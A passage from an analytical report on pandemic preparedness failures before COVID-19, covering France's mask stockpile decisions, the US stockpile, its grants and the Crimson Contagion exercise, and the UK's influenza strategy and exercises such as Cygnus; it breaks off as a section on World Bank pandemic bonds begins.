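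Deroche and colleagues point out that neither the council nor the secretariat had called for ending the state's stockpile. The doctrine was not binding and was mainly for private employers. The ministry did not check that employers had bought any masks. In a February 2020 note, it admitted that hospitals in three regions had less than 15 days' supply and that most health workers outside hospitals lacked even a minimum stock of FFP2 masks.

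The surgical masks lasted longer because the old ones had no expiry date. A new European standard in 2014 limited the bacteria that a mask could carry, but the ministry did not formally request tests until April 2017, and the results arrived only in September 2018. Based on those tests, Santé publique France, the public health agency that had absorbed EPRUS, declared all 613 million older masks unusable. That left 99 million masks, 63 million of which would expire in 2019.

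The health director, Jérôme Salomon, ordered the old masks destroyed in October 2018 and asked for 50 million new ones, with 50 million more if money was left over from a vaccine contract. The first 50 million were too few to replace the masks due to expire, and the agency did not order them until the following summer.

| | Surgical masks | FFP2 masks |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | about 1 billion | 700 million |
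| 2013 | | 380 million |
| 2016 | | 0.7 million |
| End of 2017 | 714–754 million | |
| Start of 2020 | about 100 million usable | under 1 million |

The state still had about 360 million of the rejected masks awaiting destruction when COVID-19 arrived. Marisol Touraine, health minister from 2012 to 2017, told the Senate that tests in April 2020 found they filtered almost as well as when new. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 results, which included failures in filtration as well as cleanliness.

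### Whether the backlash caused the run-down

Houssin told the National Assembly that the "violent" criticism of 2010 played a major role in weakening France's preparation. He and Bachelot had been its targets, so they had an obvious reason to blame their critics for what came later. Houssin also blamed scientific doubt about masks, budget pressure and a steady run of smaller health emergencies.

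The logic of his explanation is easy to set out. Suppose an official cares only about blame. Let p be the chance of a severe pandemic during their time in office, U the blame for being unready and W the blame for having wasted money. The official will prepare only if

p × U > (1 − p) × W

At Sharma and colleagues' rate of 20 percent per decade, p is about 6.5 percent for an official who serves three years. Blame for being unready would then have to be more than 14 times as bad as blame for waste. W is usually small, because few people notice an unused stockpile. But a false alarm draws attention to the spending, and officials who watched Bachelot's treatment in 2010 had good reason to raise their estimate of W.

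A false alarm can also discourage preparation without anyone being blamed. In 2009 the state distributed 180 million FFP2 masks and got back all but 48 million. The health director cited this low use, the size of the stock and the council's advice as reasons for the 2012 pause. He may have given too much weight to one mild pandemic, as the students in the Haifa experiment did to recent draws, but this is different from fearing ridicule.

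The timing fits this explanation fairly well for the FFP2 masks, since the pause came less than two years after the inquiries. Houssin told the senators that planning across ministries had been more or less abandoned for political and financial reasons. Bertrand, who had helped build the stockpile, blamed short-term budgeting. Neither offered a document from the time showing that an official had refused to buy masks for fear of another scandal.

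Ridicule over the 2009 response explains the loss of surgical masks much less well. Touraine told the Assemblée nationale that there were 730 million when she took office in 2012, and there were still more than 700 million at the end of 2017. So the stock barely changed while memories of the ridicule were fresh. It collapsed eight years after the inquiries, because of a test and a purchasing decision. Agnès Buzyn, the minister in 2018, did not learn of the shortage until January 2020, so she can't have left the stock unfilled to protect her reputation. The United States also did not replace the masks it had used in 2009, though it had no comparable scandal.

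Emails from 2018 point to a change of doctrine instead. In June the health ministry wrote that a target of a billion masks was "no longer justified" and that it wanted to look into reserving factory capacity. That autumn it consulted a trade association, which found only one French manufacturer willing to answer. With twelve weeks' notice, this firm could make 8.2 million masks a month in an emergency, but France could have only 15 percent of them, about 1.2 million.

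The ministry also had advice to the contrary. In September 2018, the head of Santé publique France, François Bourdillon, wrote to Salomon recommending a stock of about a billion masks, based on an expert committee's work, according to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. Deroche and colleagues found emails indicating that the ministry had the committee's wording changed before publication, from a "stock" of a billion masks to a "need" for them. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ex-patron de Santé publique France déplore que des décideurs n'aient pas cru* reports another explanation Bourdillon gave later, that a series of people involved in the decision did not really believe masks were useful for the general public.

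The backlash probably made it harder to defend spending on FFP2 masks and on planning in general. But expiry rules, the new doctrine and doubts about masks are enough to explain what happened to the surgical masks, even without the backlash.

Deroche and colleagues think the 2018 decision had no real basis except money. The conditional order for a second 50 million masks supports them, but the sum at stake was small. The Senate's own summary, *Santé publique* (2020), estimates that restoring the stock to a billion surgical masks would have cost €27 million in October 2018, compared with €450 million during the crisis. Assuming the masks kept for five years, buying them early would have saved money on average if the chance of needing them in that time was above 6 percent. Sharma and colleagues' rate implies a chance of nearly 11 percent. This calculation leaves out storage costs and uses an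 estimate made after COVID-19, but it also leaves out any infections the masks might have prevented.

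## The United States: respirators, grants and the Crimson Contagion exercise

Unlike France, the United States lost most of its respirators by handing them out during the 2009 pandemic and not replacing them. Congress let preparedness grants shrink over roughly the same period. In August 2019, the government rehearsed a severe pandemic and wrote down in detail what would fail.

### Where the respirators went

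The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal government's reserve of drugs and medical supplies. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* repeats a story that President Bill Clinton pushed for such a reserve in 1998 after reading a novel about bioterrorism. The stockpile at first held medicines and supplies for a chemical or biological attack. In 2005, amid alarm about bird flu, George W. Bush's administration drew up a national strategy for pandemic influenza. It obtained much more money for the stockpile over the next two years, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent*.

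Emergency funds that Congress approved in 2007 and 2009 paid for N95 respirators, the American counterpart of the FFP2 mask. In 2009 the stockpile distributed 85 million of them, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. *After Last Pandemic, Task Force Advised Obama to Avert Shortage of Masks* (Lucas, 2020) puts the number at about 100 million.

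By early 2020 about 12 million were left. Adding those to the 85 million suggests the stockpile held somewhat under 100 million before the pandemic. The estimate is rough because the government may have bought some of the 85 million during the pandemic and some of the 12 million afterwards.

In mid-2009, the manufacturers' trade group called for "immediate action" to restock, and Lucas reports that a task force gave the Obama administration the same advice. Neither that administration nor its successor restored the stock. It is unclear exactly how many replacements the government bought, but it can't have bought and kept many more than 12 million, since that was all it had at the end of the decade.

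On 3 March 2020 an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told Congress that the country would need 3.5 billion masks, according to The National Interest's *N95 Mask is Key to Fighting the Corona Virus*. The stockpile's N95s came to about a third of 1 percent of that. (The article's headline figure of 1 percent apparently includes 30 million ordinary face masks, which protect the wearer much less.)

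Officials sent out 90 percent of the stockpile's pandemic supplies in three shipments between 11 and 24 March. On 8 April HHS confirmed that it was deploying the remaining protective equipment (Biesecker 2020, *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*).

| N95 respirators | |
|---|---|
| Stock before the 2009 pandemic | somewhat under 100 million (rough estimate) |
| Distributed in 2009 | 85 million (Lucas: about 100 million) |
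| Bought after 2009 and still in stock in 2020 | unknown, about 12 million at most |
| Stock in early 2020 | about 12 million |
| Official estimate of need, March 2020 | 3.5 billion |

A full restocking would have helped only briefly, though the failure to restock drew a lot of blame in 2020. If the 3.5 billion masks were meant to last a year, 85 million would have lasted about nine days, and the 12 million that remained a little over one. Former managers of the stockpile told The Heritage Foundation that it was meant to top up the supplies of hospitals and states, and was never intended to supply the whole country for months. Most hospitals and states had little of their own.

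### Why the government did not restock

The stockpile had about $600 million a year, and its managers gave priority to lifesaving drugs and equipment, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020). The HHS Office of Inspector General reported in an audit, *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), that managers first set aside money for staff, security and other fixed costs. They spent the rest on purchases that the law required or an advisory group of federal agencies recommended, and on maintaining existing stock.

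Some of the stockpile's costs came from decisions made by a separate federal agency, BARDA, which pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and buys the first supplies. The stockpile must then store these products and replace them when they expire, so each new one adds to its costs for years. The stockpile's budget declined overall between 2010 and 2017. The CDC ran the stockpile until 2018, and officials told the auditors that they could not request more money for it without taking some from other CDC programmes.

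Greg Burel, a former director of the stockpile, told the Senate in June 2020 that the advisory group had therefore recommended against buying goods that were normally available commercially, such as protective equipment. The policy makes sense for a chemical attack on one city, because suppliers elsewhere can send masks but nobody sells nerve-agent antidotes in bulk. It fails in a pandemic, when hospitals everywhere need masks at once.

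American hospitals and manufacturers generally saved money by keeping as little stock as possible, and states had no stockpiles of their own. They all relied on a market supplied largely from abroad. The government's own reviews of the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic had stressed the need for American factories that could make protective equipment.

A tight budget can't fully explain why the government didn't replace the respirators it used in 2009. If a respirator cost a dollar in bulk and lasted five years, keeping 85 million in stock would have cost $17 million a year, about 3 percent of the stockpile's budget. Buying the 3.5 billion needed for a severe pandemic, however, would have taken almost six years' entire budget. The government could not have stored that many without far more funding, so it needed factories that could expand production quickly.

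### The grants to states and hospitals

The federal government also pays others to prepare, mostly through two yearly grants that date from the months after the attacks of September 2001. The CDC gives one to state and local health departments for things like laboratories and disease surveillance. HHS runs the other, which helps hospitals and their local partners plan for emergencies.

Farberman, McKillop and colleagues (2020) report in *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* that the CDC grants fell from $940 million in fiscal year 2002 to $675 million in 2020, and the hospital grants from $515 million in 2004 to $275.5 million. Their employer, Trust for America's Health, campaigns for more public health spending, but Greenberg (2020), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, took almost identical figures from government budget documents. His figures imply that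 the two grants together fell by 35 percent between 2003 and 2020. After adjusting for inflation, they fell from over $2 billion to a little under $1 billion.

| Grant | Early peak | 2020 | Fall before inflation | Fall after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States and localities | $940 million (2002) | $675 million | 28% | about 50% |
| Hospitals | $515 million (2004) | $275.5 million | 47% | about 60% |
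| Both, from 2003 | $1,454 million | $950 million | 35% | over 50% |

Later estimates from the same campaign group are similar. Trust for America's Health (2022) calculated that the hospital grants had been cut by 62 percent in constant dollars by 2021.

These comparisons all start near a peak in funding, because Congress spent heavily after the anthrax letters, some of which reached Capitol Hill. Some of the early money also bought equipment that laboratories don't need to replace every year. Funding was therefore likely to fall, and the 2020 grants were still large compared with what states had received before 2001. The percentages show that Congress lost interest, but they don't measure how much money was enough.

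The grants to hospitals, at least, were small from the beginning. Congress first gave hospitals $135 million, while the American Hospital Association, which represents the hospitals that would have received the money, estimated in 2003 that they needed more than $11 billion to be ready for an attack with a weapon of mass destruction (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). A hospital lobbyist testified that New York City hospitals spent an average of $5.5 million each on preparedness in 2002 and 2003, of which the federal government contributed about $75,000. Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Fed up-and-down budgeting after 9/11 undercut hospital preparedness* reports this testimony and adds that the yearly $515 million lasted only two years.

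The decline spanned three presidencies. Donald Trump's 2018 budget proposed further cuts, including one of more than $100 million, or 17 percent, to programmes for hospitals and laboratories. Congress refused and raised funding slightly. A lobbyist for public health schools told Greenberg that the proposed cuts still had an effect, because his side had to defend existing budgets when it might have argued for bigger ones.

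Funding rose again during outbreaks. Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds for Ebola, according to an article carried by Pulse Uganda. Some of the extra money went to hospitals, and it seems to have made them better prepared. About 70 percent of hospital administrators said in 2014 that their hospitals were unprepared for a disease like Ebola, compared with 14 percent in 2017. These were their own opinions, and preparing for a few Ebola patients is very different from preparing for thousands with a respiratory infection. The administrators also warned that they would struggle to stay prepared because of their other expenses.

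### Whether fear of bioterrorism took the money

Public health researchers have long complained that the focus on bioterrorism crowded out everything else. Sandro Galea, dean of public health at Boston University, told Greenberg that discussion of investing in the public health system had been "utterly sidelined".

The stockpile's purchases support him. The last plan before the pandemic, for 2017 and 2018, listed procurement contracts covering anthrax, smallpox, the bacterium *Burkholderia*, chemical weapons, radiation and influenza. None was specifically for protective equipment other than gloves. Greenberg counted nearly 50 mentions of preparing for anthrax in the plan and 15 of emerging infectious disease. According to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, BARDA had by then signed contracts worth more than $2 billion for products such as anthrax vaccines and antitoxins, smallpox vaccine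 and treatments for botulism. The stockpile would have to replace many of these as they expired.

Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and the 2001 letters killed five people. Four influenza pandemics in about a century had each killed far more. But a large, well-organised anthrax attack could kill many thousands, and there is no record of such attacks from which to estimate their yearly probability. The government was also right that it had to buy anthrax and smallpox vaccine itself. Crystal Watson, a Johns Hopkins University researcher who had helped assess the stockpile, asked Greenberg who else would buy a vaccine to protect the population against smallpox.

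Across the whole government the imbalance was smaller. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated that programmes to protect Americans' health from attacks, accidents and epidemics would receive $12.9 billion in fiscal year 2017. About 13 percent (roughly $1.7 billion) was for bioterrorism, 10 percent (roughly $1.3 billion) for pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, and about 20 percent for radiological and nuclear threats. More than half went to work useful in several kinds of emergency, such as strengthening hospitals and health departments.

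Fear of bioterrorism also led to much of the funding that later shrank. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill that Bush signed in January 2002. Of this, $1.1 billion went to improvements including disease surveillance and extra hospital capacity, and laboratories used the new funding to upgrade equipment and hire staff. All of this would be useful in a pandemic. Without the anthrax letters, Congress would probably have spent less on public health, and there is little reason to think it would have spent the difference on influenza.

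So the claim of diversion is plausible for the stockpile, which had a roughly fixed budget and a growing list of products to replace. But the advisers also objected to buying ordinary commercial goods, which might have kept respirators off the list even if the anthrax products had cost nothing. The claim is much weaker for federal spending as a whole.

Dread, in Slovic's sense, doesn't explain the priority given to bioterrorism very well either. A severe pandemic is also lethal, catastrophic and involuntary, so it should frighten people in much the same way. Anthrax differed because members of Congress had recently experienced an attack themselves. That fits the Haifa experiment, in which recent draws had more influence than earlier ones, better than it fits the surveys of dread.

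### What Crimson Contagion rehearsed

From January to August 2019, HHS ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion, ending with a simulation from 13 to 16 August. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes it in detail. The participants included 12 states, 87 hospitals, 19 federal departments and agencies, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, and 74 local health departments or regional coalitions. More than 100 private organisations and the White House National Security Council also took part.

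In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and fly home with it. The first American case appears in Chicago. The vaccine in the stockpile doesn't match the strain, so it can serve only as a first, priming dose. The players joined in 47 days after the first American case, when the WHO had already declared a pandemic. Forecasts projected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States, where COVID-19 later killed more than a million people.

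The participants first had trouble working out who was in charge. Federal plans gave HHS the lead, but it had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them for helping. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the response to hurricanes and floods, had both the powers and a disaster fund, but the law's definition of a "major disaster" did not mention pandemics, so participants were unsure whether they could use the fund. HHS sent the White House a briefing on the first day, and FEMA sent one with partly different information on the second. The two agencies' computer systems were not connected, so staff copied requests from one to the other by hand.

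Money was the next problem. Vaccine manufacturing alone would cost $6.2 billion, and HHS would have to request it from Congress, which could often take two months or more. Meanwhile, other countries would buy up the available supplies. HHS recommended that officials and Congress consider a $10 billion contingency fund. The infectious disease reserve that Congress had set up in 2018 held $135 million when COVID-19 arrived, a little over 1 percent of $10 billion.

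HHS also found that the country lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough of almost anything it would need, including vaccines, syringes and N95s. Imports would not make up the shortage, because world production would fall short too. States didn't know how to request supplies or how the federal government would divide the stockpile. Participants were confused when states closed schools at different times.

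Several of these problems recurred within months. On 19 March 2020 the White House replaced HHS with FEMA as the lead agency. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that this change disrupted communication between the states and the stockpile. States competed with one another and with the federal government for protective equipment and ventilators.

The exercise began when the virus was already spreading widely, so the players did not practise the first weeks, when testing and tracing can do the most good. According to the auditors, federal exercises in general did not plan for mass testing, because officials expected to recognise influenza by its symptoms. The country needed coronavirus tests early because people can spread the virus before or without developing symptoms, but the stockpile had very little testing equipment.

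### What changed before the outbreak

According to HuffPost, the *New York Times* reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. The auditors, however, said agencies had no time to act because HHS issued its findings in January 2020, just as COVID-19 was emerging.

The lack of time is only a partial excuse. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October, but senior officials had watched the exercise in August. They had a few months to settle which department would lead, or to write instructions for states on requesting supplies, though no one could have built respirator factories or got a $10 billion fund through Congress by January. States said they would use the results to improve their own plans. In September Trump signed an order on modernising influenza vaccines, which asked HHS to estimate the cost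 of expanding production in the United States.

The finding about factories had also appeared in the reviews after 2009 and 2014. The government had years to act on it, so the late publication of one exercise doesn't excuse the shortage of masks.

### The White House biosecurity office

In spring 2018 John Bolton, the new national security adviser, broke up the directorate for global health security and biodefence at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. As part of a wider reorganisation, he gave its work to a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Critics of the pandemic response in 2020 often pointed to this decision.

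One account holds that the country lost its early warning and its coordinator. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Public Health Financing* cites a March 2020 article by Beth Cameron, a former head of the office, titled "I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it." In early 2017, Watson and Watson had urged the new administration to appoint a White House leader responsible only for health security, because the work was spread over so many departments that no one else could coordinate it. After the reorganisation, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also asked for a senior leader, but the White House did not name one.

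Bolton and Tim Morrison, a former senior director at the council, denied that the council had lost its focus on such threats and said that a merged directorate carried on the same work. The administration also published a national biodefence strategy in 2018 and set up a steering committee under the health secretary. Greenberg concluded that the complaints were reasonable but that the change could have been more a streamlining than a loss of capacity.

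Crimson Contagion provides some evidence about the merger's effects, since it took place more than a year afterward. The council took part and managed to hold an emergency meeting online. The participants' confusion over who was in charge came partly from contradictory presidential directives of 2003 and 2016, so the merger did not cause it. But HHS suggested that the council set up a working group to clarify the directives, a job a dedicated office would have been well placed to do earlier. It is impossible to know whether such an office would have done so, or would have persuaded the president to act faster in January 2020.

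Two less famous reorganisations did more demonstrable harm. In mid-2017 the HHS office responsible for preparedness began restructuring, and the advisory group that recommended what to buy for the stockpile did not meet from 2018 to 2020. No one carried out the yearly stockpile review required by law, so managers were still using a review from 2016 when the pandemic began. In October 2018 HHS moved the stockpile from the CDC to the same preparedness office. When the HHS Office of Inspector General asked for the integration plan, staff said they had never seen one. In 2020 stockpile employees had to take time away from the pandemic response to explain to their new colleagues how they allocated masks.

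## The United Kingdom: pandemic exercises and the plan for influenza

The United Kingdom had less excuse than most countries for being unprepared. Its government had long ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks it faced, published a national strategy for responding to it, and held repeated exercises. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared.

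*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the inquiry, which can compel people to hand over documents and give evidence. She wrote with hindsight, and many of her witnesses had reputations to protect, but much of her account rests on papers that officials wrote before 2020.

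### A strategy for coping with deaths

The Department of Health published the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in November 2011, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted it too. It followed a review of the 2009 pandemic by Deirdre Hine, who judged the British response "proportionate and effective" but warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. The pandemic was mild, which led to accusations of waste against French officials and, in Hallett's view, gave British officials a false sense of security.

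The planners assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those people would die if no treatment worked. For the 67 million people living in the UK in 2020, that gives

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

They aimed to be able to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Coping meant keeping hospitals, care services and mortuaries working. The planners thought containing a new virus abroad or as it arrived in Britain would almost certainly be impossible, and they did not expect local measures to "buy time". The government would advise people on hygiene and on staying at home when ill, encourage everyone else to carry on as normally as possible, and use legal force only as a last resort.

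Hallett distinguishes two ways of doing more than this. Mitigation slows an epidemic so that hospitals face a later and lower peak, although about as many people catch the disease in the end. Suppression cuts infections so sharply that the epidemic shrinks, and most people escape infection at least for a time. The strategy called the effectiveness of mitigation "not certain" and did not mention suppression.

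Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that he had inherited "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic" when the country needed one for preventing it. He had a motive to blame the strategy, since he had held the job for eighteen months before the outbreak without changing it, but its text supports his description.

No one revised the strategy in the eight years before COVID-19, so it included no lessons from the MERS outbreak in South Korea, the Ebola epidemic or any exercise held after 2011. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", by which they meant a minor update.

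### What the exercises rehearsed

Hallett's timeline lists thirteen key exercises between 2003 and 2018. Six concerned pandemic influenza and five concerned a coronavirus, so British officials had considered the kind of virus that arrived in 2020. But none simulated a new disease other than influenza spreading through the whole population.

The coronavirus exercises began with SARS. In June 2003 Exercise Shipshape, for England and Wales, highlighted contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and the need for a care home plan. That December an exercise in Northern Ireland showed that officials needed to talk more about preventing a virus's initial spread, not only about dealing with its effects. Two years later the Health Protection Agency reported that tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation had controlled SARS abroad without a vaccine, an effective treatment or a rapid test.

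Exercise Winter Willow rehearsed an influenza pandemic across the UK in January and February 2007. The next UK-wide influenza exercise on the timeline came almost ten years later. For the inquiry, two specialists in health inequality, Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, examined papers from Winter Willow and eleven later exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

Exercise Alice took place in London in February 2016. Officials from the Department of Health, NHS England and Public Health England, the agency then responsible for controlling infectious disease, imagined that three patients had come to hospital with MERS. In the scenario, the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. The officials asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They debated whether to ask people to isolate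 or force them to, and considered housing people in hotels.

They agreed on twelve actions. One was to develop a MERS test, with a plan for producing it on a larger scale. They also wanted a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The department was responsible for assigning the actions but never did. Christopher Wormald, its most senior civil servant, told the inquiry that the department had partly carried out some of them. It completed neither the briefing paper nor the plan for quarantine.

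Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. Over three days, more than 950 people rehearsed the response to the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. They came from the Department of Health and twelve other departments, the devolved nations, the health service, six prisons and eight of the 42 local resilience forums, in which councils, emergency services and other local bodies plan together. Much of the exercise consisted of four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

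Its report contained four main conclusions and 22 detailed lessons. The bluntest was that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care and services for the dead could not expand enough. Organisations had planned separately. Many participants relied on their memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of consulting the written plans. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would need a lot of help to take them.

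Cygnus therefore cast doubt on Britain's readiness even for influenza. But like Crimson Contagion in the United States, it began about seven weeks into the simulated outbreak, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early.

Few people outside central government could act on the findings of either exercise. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. The association learned of Alice in autumn 2022, through the inquiry. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine "would have changed what we were doing" in local planning.

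### What happened after Cygnus

In February 2017 Theresa May, then prime minister, told a committee of ministers that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. According to Hallett, no one at the meeting mentioned the conclusion that Britain's plans were insufficient. But the ministers asked for work that went beyond the 2011 strategy. They wanted officials to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at "more radical measures" against transmission.

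The following month the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the programme. Its work plan covered hospital triage, social care, excess deaths, staff absence and a draft emergency law. It left out all three of the ministers' requests.

The programme soon fell behind. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies secretariat, warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough people to it. The board was meant to finish in early 2018. In April that year two ministers wrote that "a lot has been achieved", but they set out another twelve months of work and promised a further report in early 2019.

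In November 2018 Hammond told the board that planning for a departure from the European Union without a deal had grown sharply in the previous few months. This planning, called Operation Yellowhammer, covered problems such as medicine shortages and disruption at ports. In January 2019 her secretariat paused everything except no-deal preparations and a few essential tasks. The board did not meet for a year, and fully resumed its work only on 23 January 2020, the day China locked down Wuhan. The ministers' committee above it had not met since February 2017.

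In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete, so officials had carried out at most eight by the start of that year. They had drafted the emergency law and done some of the work on excess deaths. According to government papers published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), they had also reviewed their standby research contracts and extended three of them to diseases other than influenza. The unfinished work included the review of the 2011 strategy and plans to expand hospital and social care.

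The devolved governments had similar difficulties. Scotland's board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, and Scotland had not completed eight of the 22 lessons when the pandemic began, including fitting staff with protective masks. Welsh officials seem to have waited for the UK government to update the strategy first. In Northern Ireland, work on expanding health and social care was on hold throughout 2019, and an internal email in November that year called the state of the emergency planning branch "dire".

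Ministers replied that the no-deal planning had also helped. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the inquiry that the planning had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Michael Gove, who was in charge of no-deal planning, agreed. The inquiry also heard that officials had learned more about supply chains, built closer links with industry and increased stocks of critical medicines.

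Some of these benefits would have been useful in any emergency, but they did not replace the work that officials had put aside, such as deciding how care homes would manage. Brexit does not explain all of the delay. The board had missed its first deadline before the surge in no-deal work that Hammond described, and she had complained about staffing more than a year before that surge. Hallett concluded that the programme would have finished late in any case. A Cabinet Office official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the government to reassign staff.

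### The gap between two plans

If officials had carried out all 22 lessons, Britain would have been better prepared for an influenza pandemic but would still have lacked a system for testing, tracing and isolating people on a large scale. In a statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, Hallett cited such a system as a vitally important example of what was missing.

This was partly because officials planned for infectious disease in two separate ways. After Ebola, NHS England set up a programme for "high consequence infectious diseases", rare and deadly infections such as MERS. It used methods that the influenza planners had largely ruled out, including isolating patients and tracing their contacts. But its four new centres for airborne infections had only eight beds between them, and Public Health England regarded a few hundred cases as "large scale".

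| | High consequence infectious disease | Pandemic influenza | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | a few hundred cases | half the population ill | most of the population infected |
| Deaths in the UK | up to 100 | up to 837,500 | over 225,000 by June 2023 |
| Main response | isolate patients, trace contacts | treat the sick, keep services running | lockdowns, mass testing and tracing |

COVID-19 fell between the two. Emma Reed, the department's director of emergency preparedness, said officials had expected an emerging disease to stay within hospitals and other health settings and to kill few people. According to a summary by NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, she knew of no conversations about planning for self-isolation, closed borders or mass quarantine. She may not have known of the discussions at Alice, or may have forgotten them.

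The influenza planners had expected their work to transfer to other diseases. Officials used the phrase "ready for flu, ready for anything", and according to the strategy, the government could adapt its plans to an outbreak like SARS. This was reasonable for hospital beds and protective equipment but wrong for controlling the spread of a virus, because the influenza plan contained so few control measures to adapt.

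The planners' focus on influenza was more reasonable than it may now seem. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the inquiry that influenza was still the biggest predictable threat of its kind. Influenza also passes from one person to the next faster than SARS did, which leaves less time to find contacts. The SARS exercises would have been an imperfect guide to COVID-19. People rarely spread SARS without having symptoms, but many spread COVID-19 that way, so expanding the methods used in 2003 might not have been enough.

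Hancock argued that choosing the wrong virus was a smaller mistake than assuming that no one could stop it. The death toll gives his argument some support. COVID-19 killed fewer people in the UK in more than three years than the maximum that planners had hoped to cope with in 15 weeks. Lockdowns and vaccines reduced the toll, so it doesn't show how many people would have died under the old strategy. But the prospect of deaths on roughly the scale planned for was enough to make ministers abandon the plan, and they might well have done the same in a severe influenza pandemic.

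When they did, they had little to replace it with. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that the government had no guidelines on when to impose a lockdown and no clear idea of what one would achieve. The Treasury had no plan for paying people to stay at home. George Osborne, chancellor until July 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had one, because nobody thought such a policy possible until China tried it.

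This defence is fair for a national lockdown lasting months, but weaker for smaller measures. Participants in Alice had discussed quarantine in hotels, and in 2017 ministers had asked about keeping some workers at home, so Hallett's criticism does not depend entirely on hindsight.

### Whether more money would have prevented it

Some of Britain's weaknesses came from a lack of money. Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, said the health service had run at full capacity every winter for more than a decade. It was short of staff, and many hospital buildings in England were unfit for use. Between 2009 and January 2020, the government committed only about £3.8 million to research projects that scientists could start as soon as a pandemic began. That is roughly £380,000 a year, or 0.04 percent of the £1 billion its main health research body spends annually.

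But a larger budget for the same strategy would have gone mainly to what the strategy called for. Hospitals might have had more beds, and councils might have had more room for the dead. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, said the agency had never planned to carry out mass testing or mass contact tracing. It tested for surveillance and research, and expected other laboratories, mostly in the health service, to do the rest of the testing. No one had asked it to build a bigger system, so extra money probably would not have produced one.

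Some of the missing work would also have taken little time. A briefing paper on South Korea and a first comparison of quarantine and self-isolation would each have taken an official a few weeks. The department put a separate study of quarantine in East Asia on hold in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise". Staff were scarce, so some work had to wait. The belief that a pandemic would be influenza, and that no one could contain influenza, probably helped determine which work was delayed.

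This failure differs from the American one over respirators, which officials knew they would need but did not buy. British officials had a plan for pandemic influenza, though they had not finished preparing even for that, and they had almost no plan for controlling a disease like COVID-19. In terms of expected annual loss, they concentrated on the loss from influenza and treated the loss from diseases like COVID-19 as close to zero.

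No government can keep a detailed plan for every kind of pandemic. Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser when COVID-19 struck, recommended building "generic capabilities" that would help against many diseases. Hallett thinks the UK should have invested in testing and tracing that it could expand quickly, though she accepts that this would have been expensive.

A rough calculation suggests that it could have been worth the price. She cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the government more than £376 billion. At Sharma and colleagues' rate of 20 percent per decade, that is an expected cost of about £8 billion a year. A standing system with a hypothetical cost of £400 million a year would have paid for itself if it reduced that expected cost by 5 percent, before counting any lives saved. It might not have achieved this, since a virus that spreads without symptoms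 might have spread too fast for the system to contain. But officials expected to trace only a few hundred people, so they had no reason to make the calculation.

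## Pandemic insurance and the World Bank's pandemic bonds

The amount an institution pays for insurance each year is better evidence of how much it values protection than anything its leaders say. In 2017 and 2018, insurers and banks introduced two new kinds of pandemic cover, one for the world's poorest countries and one for large businesses. Donor governments bought a modest amount of cover for the poor countries, and businesses bought almost none.

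### How the pandemic bonds worked

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in May 2016. Money had been slow to arrive during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and the facility was meant to supply it quickly next time. The bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said in its *First-ever insurance and pandemic bonds will save lives and protect economies* (2016) that pandemics posed "some of the biggest threats in the world" to lives and economies.

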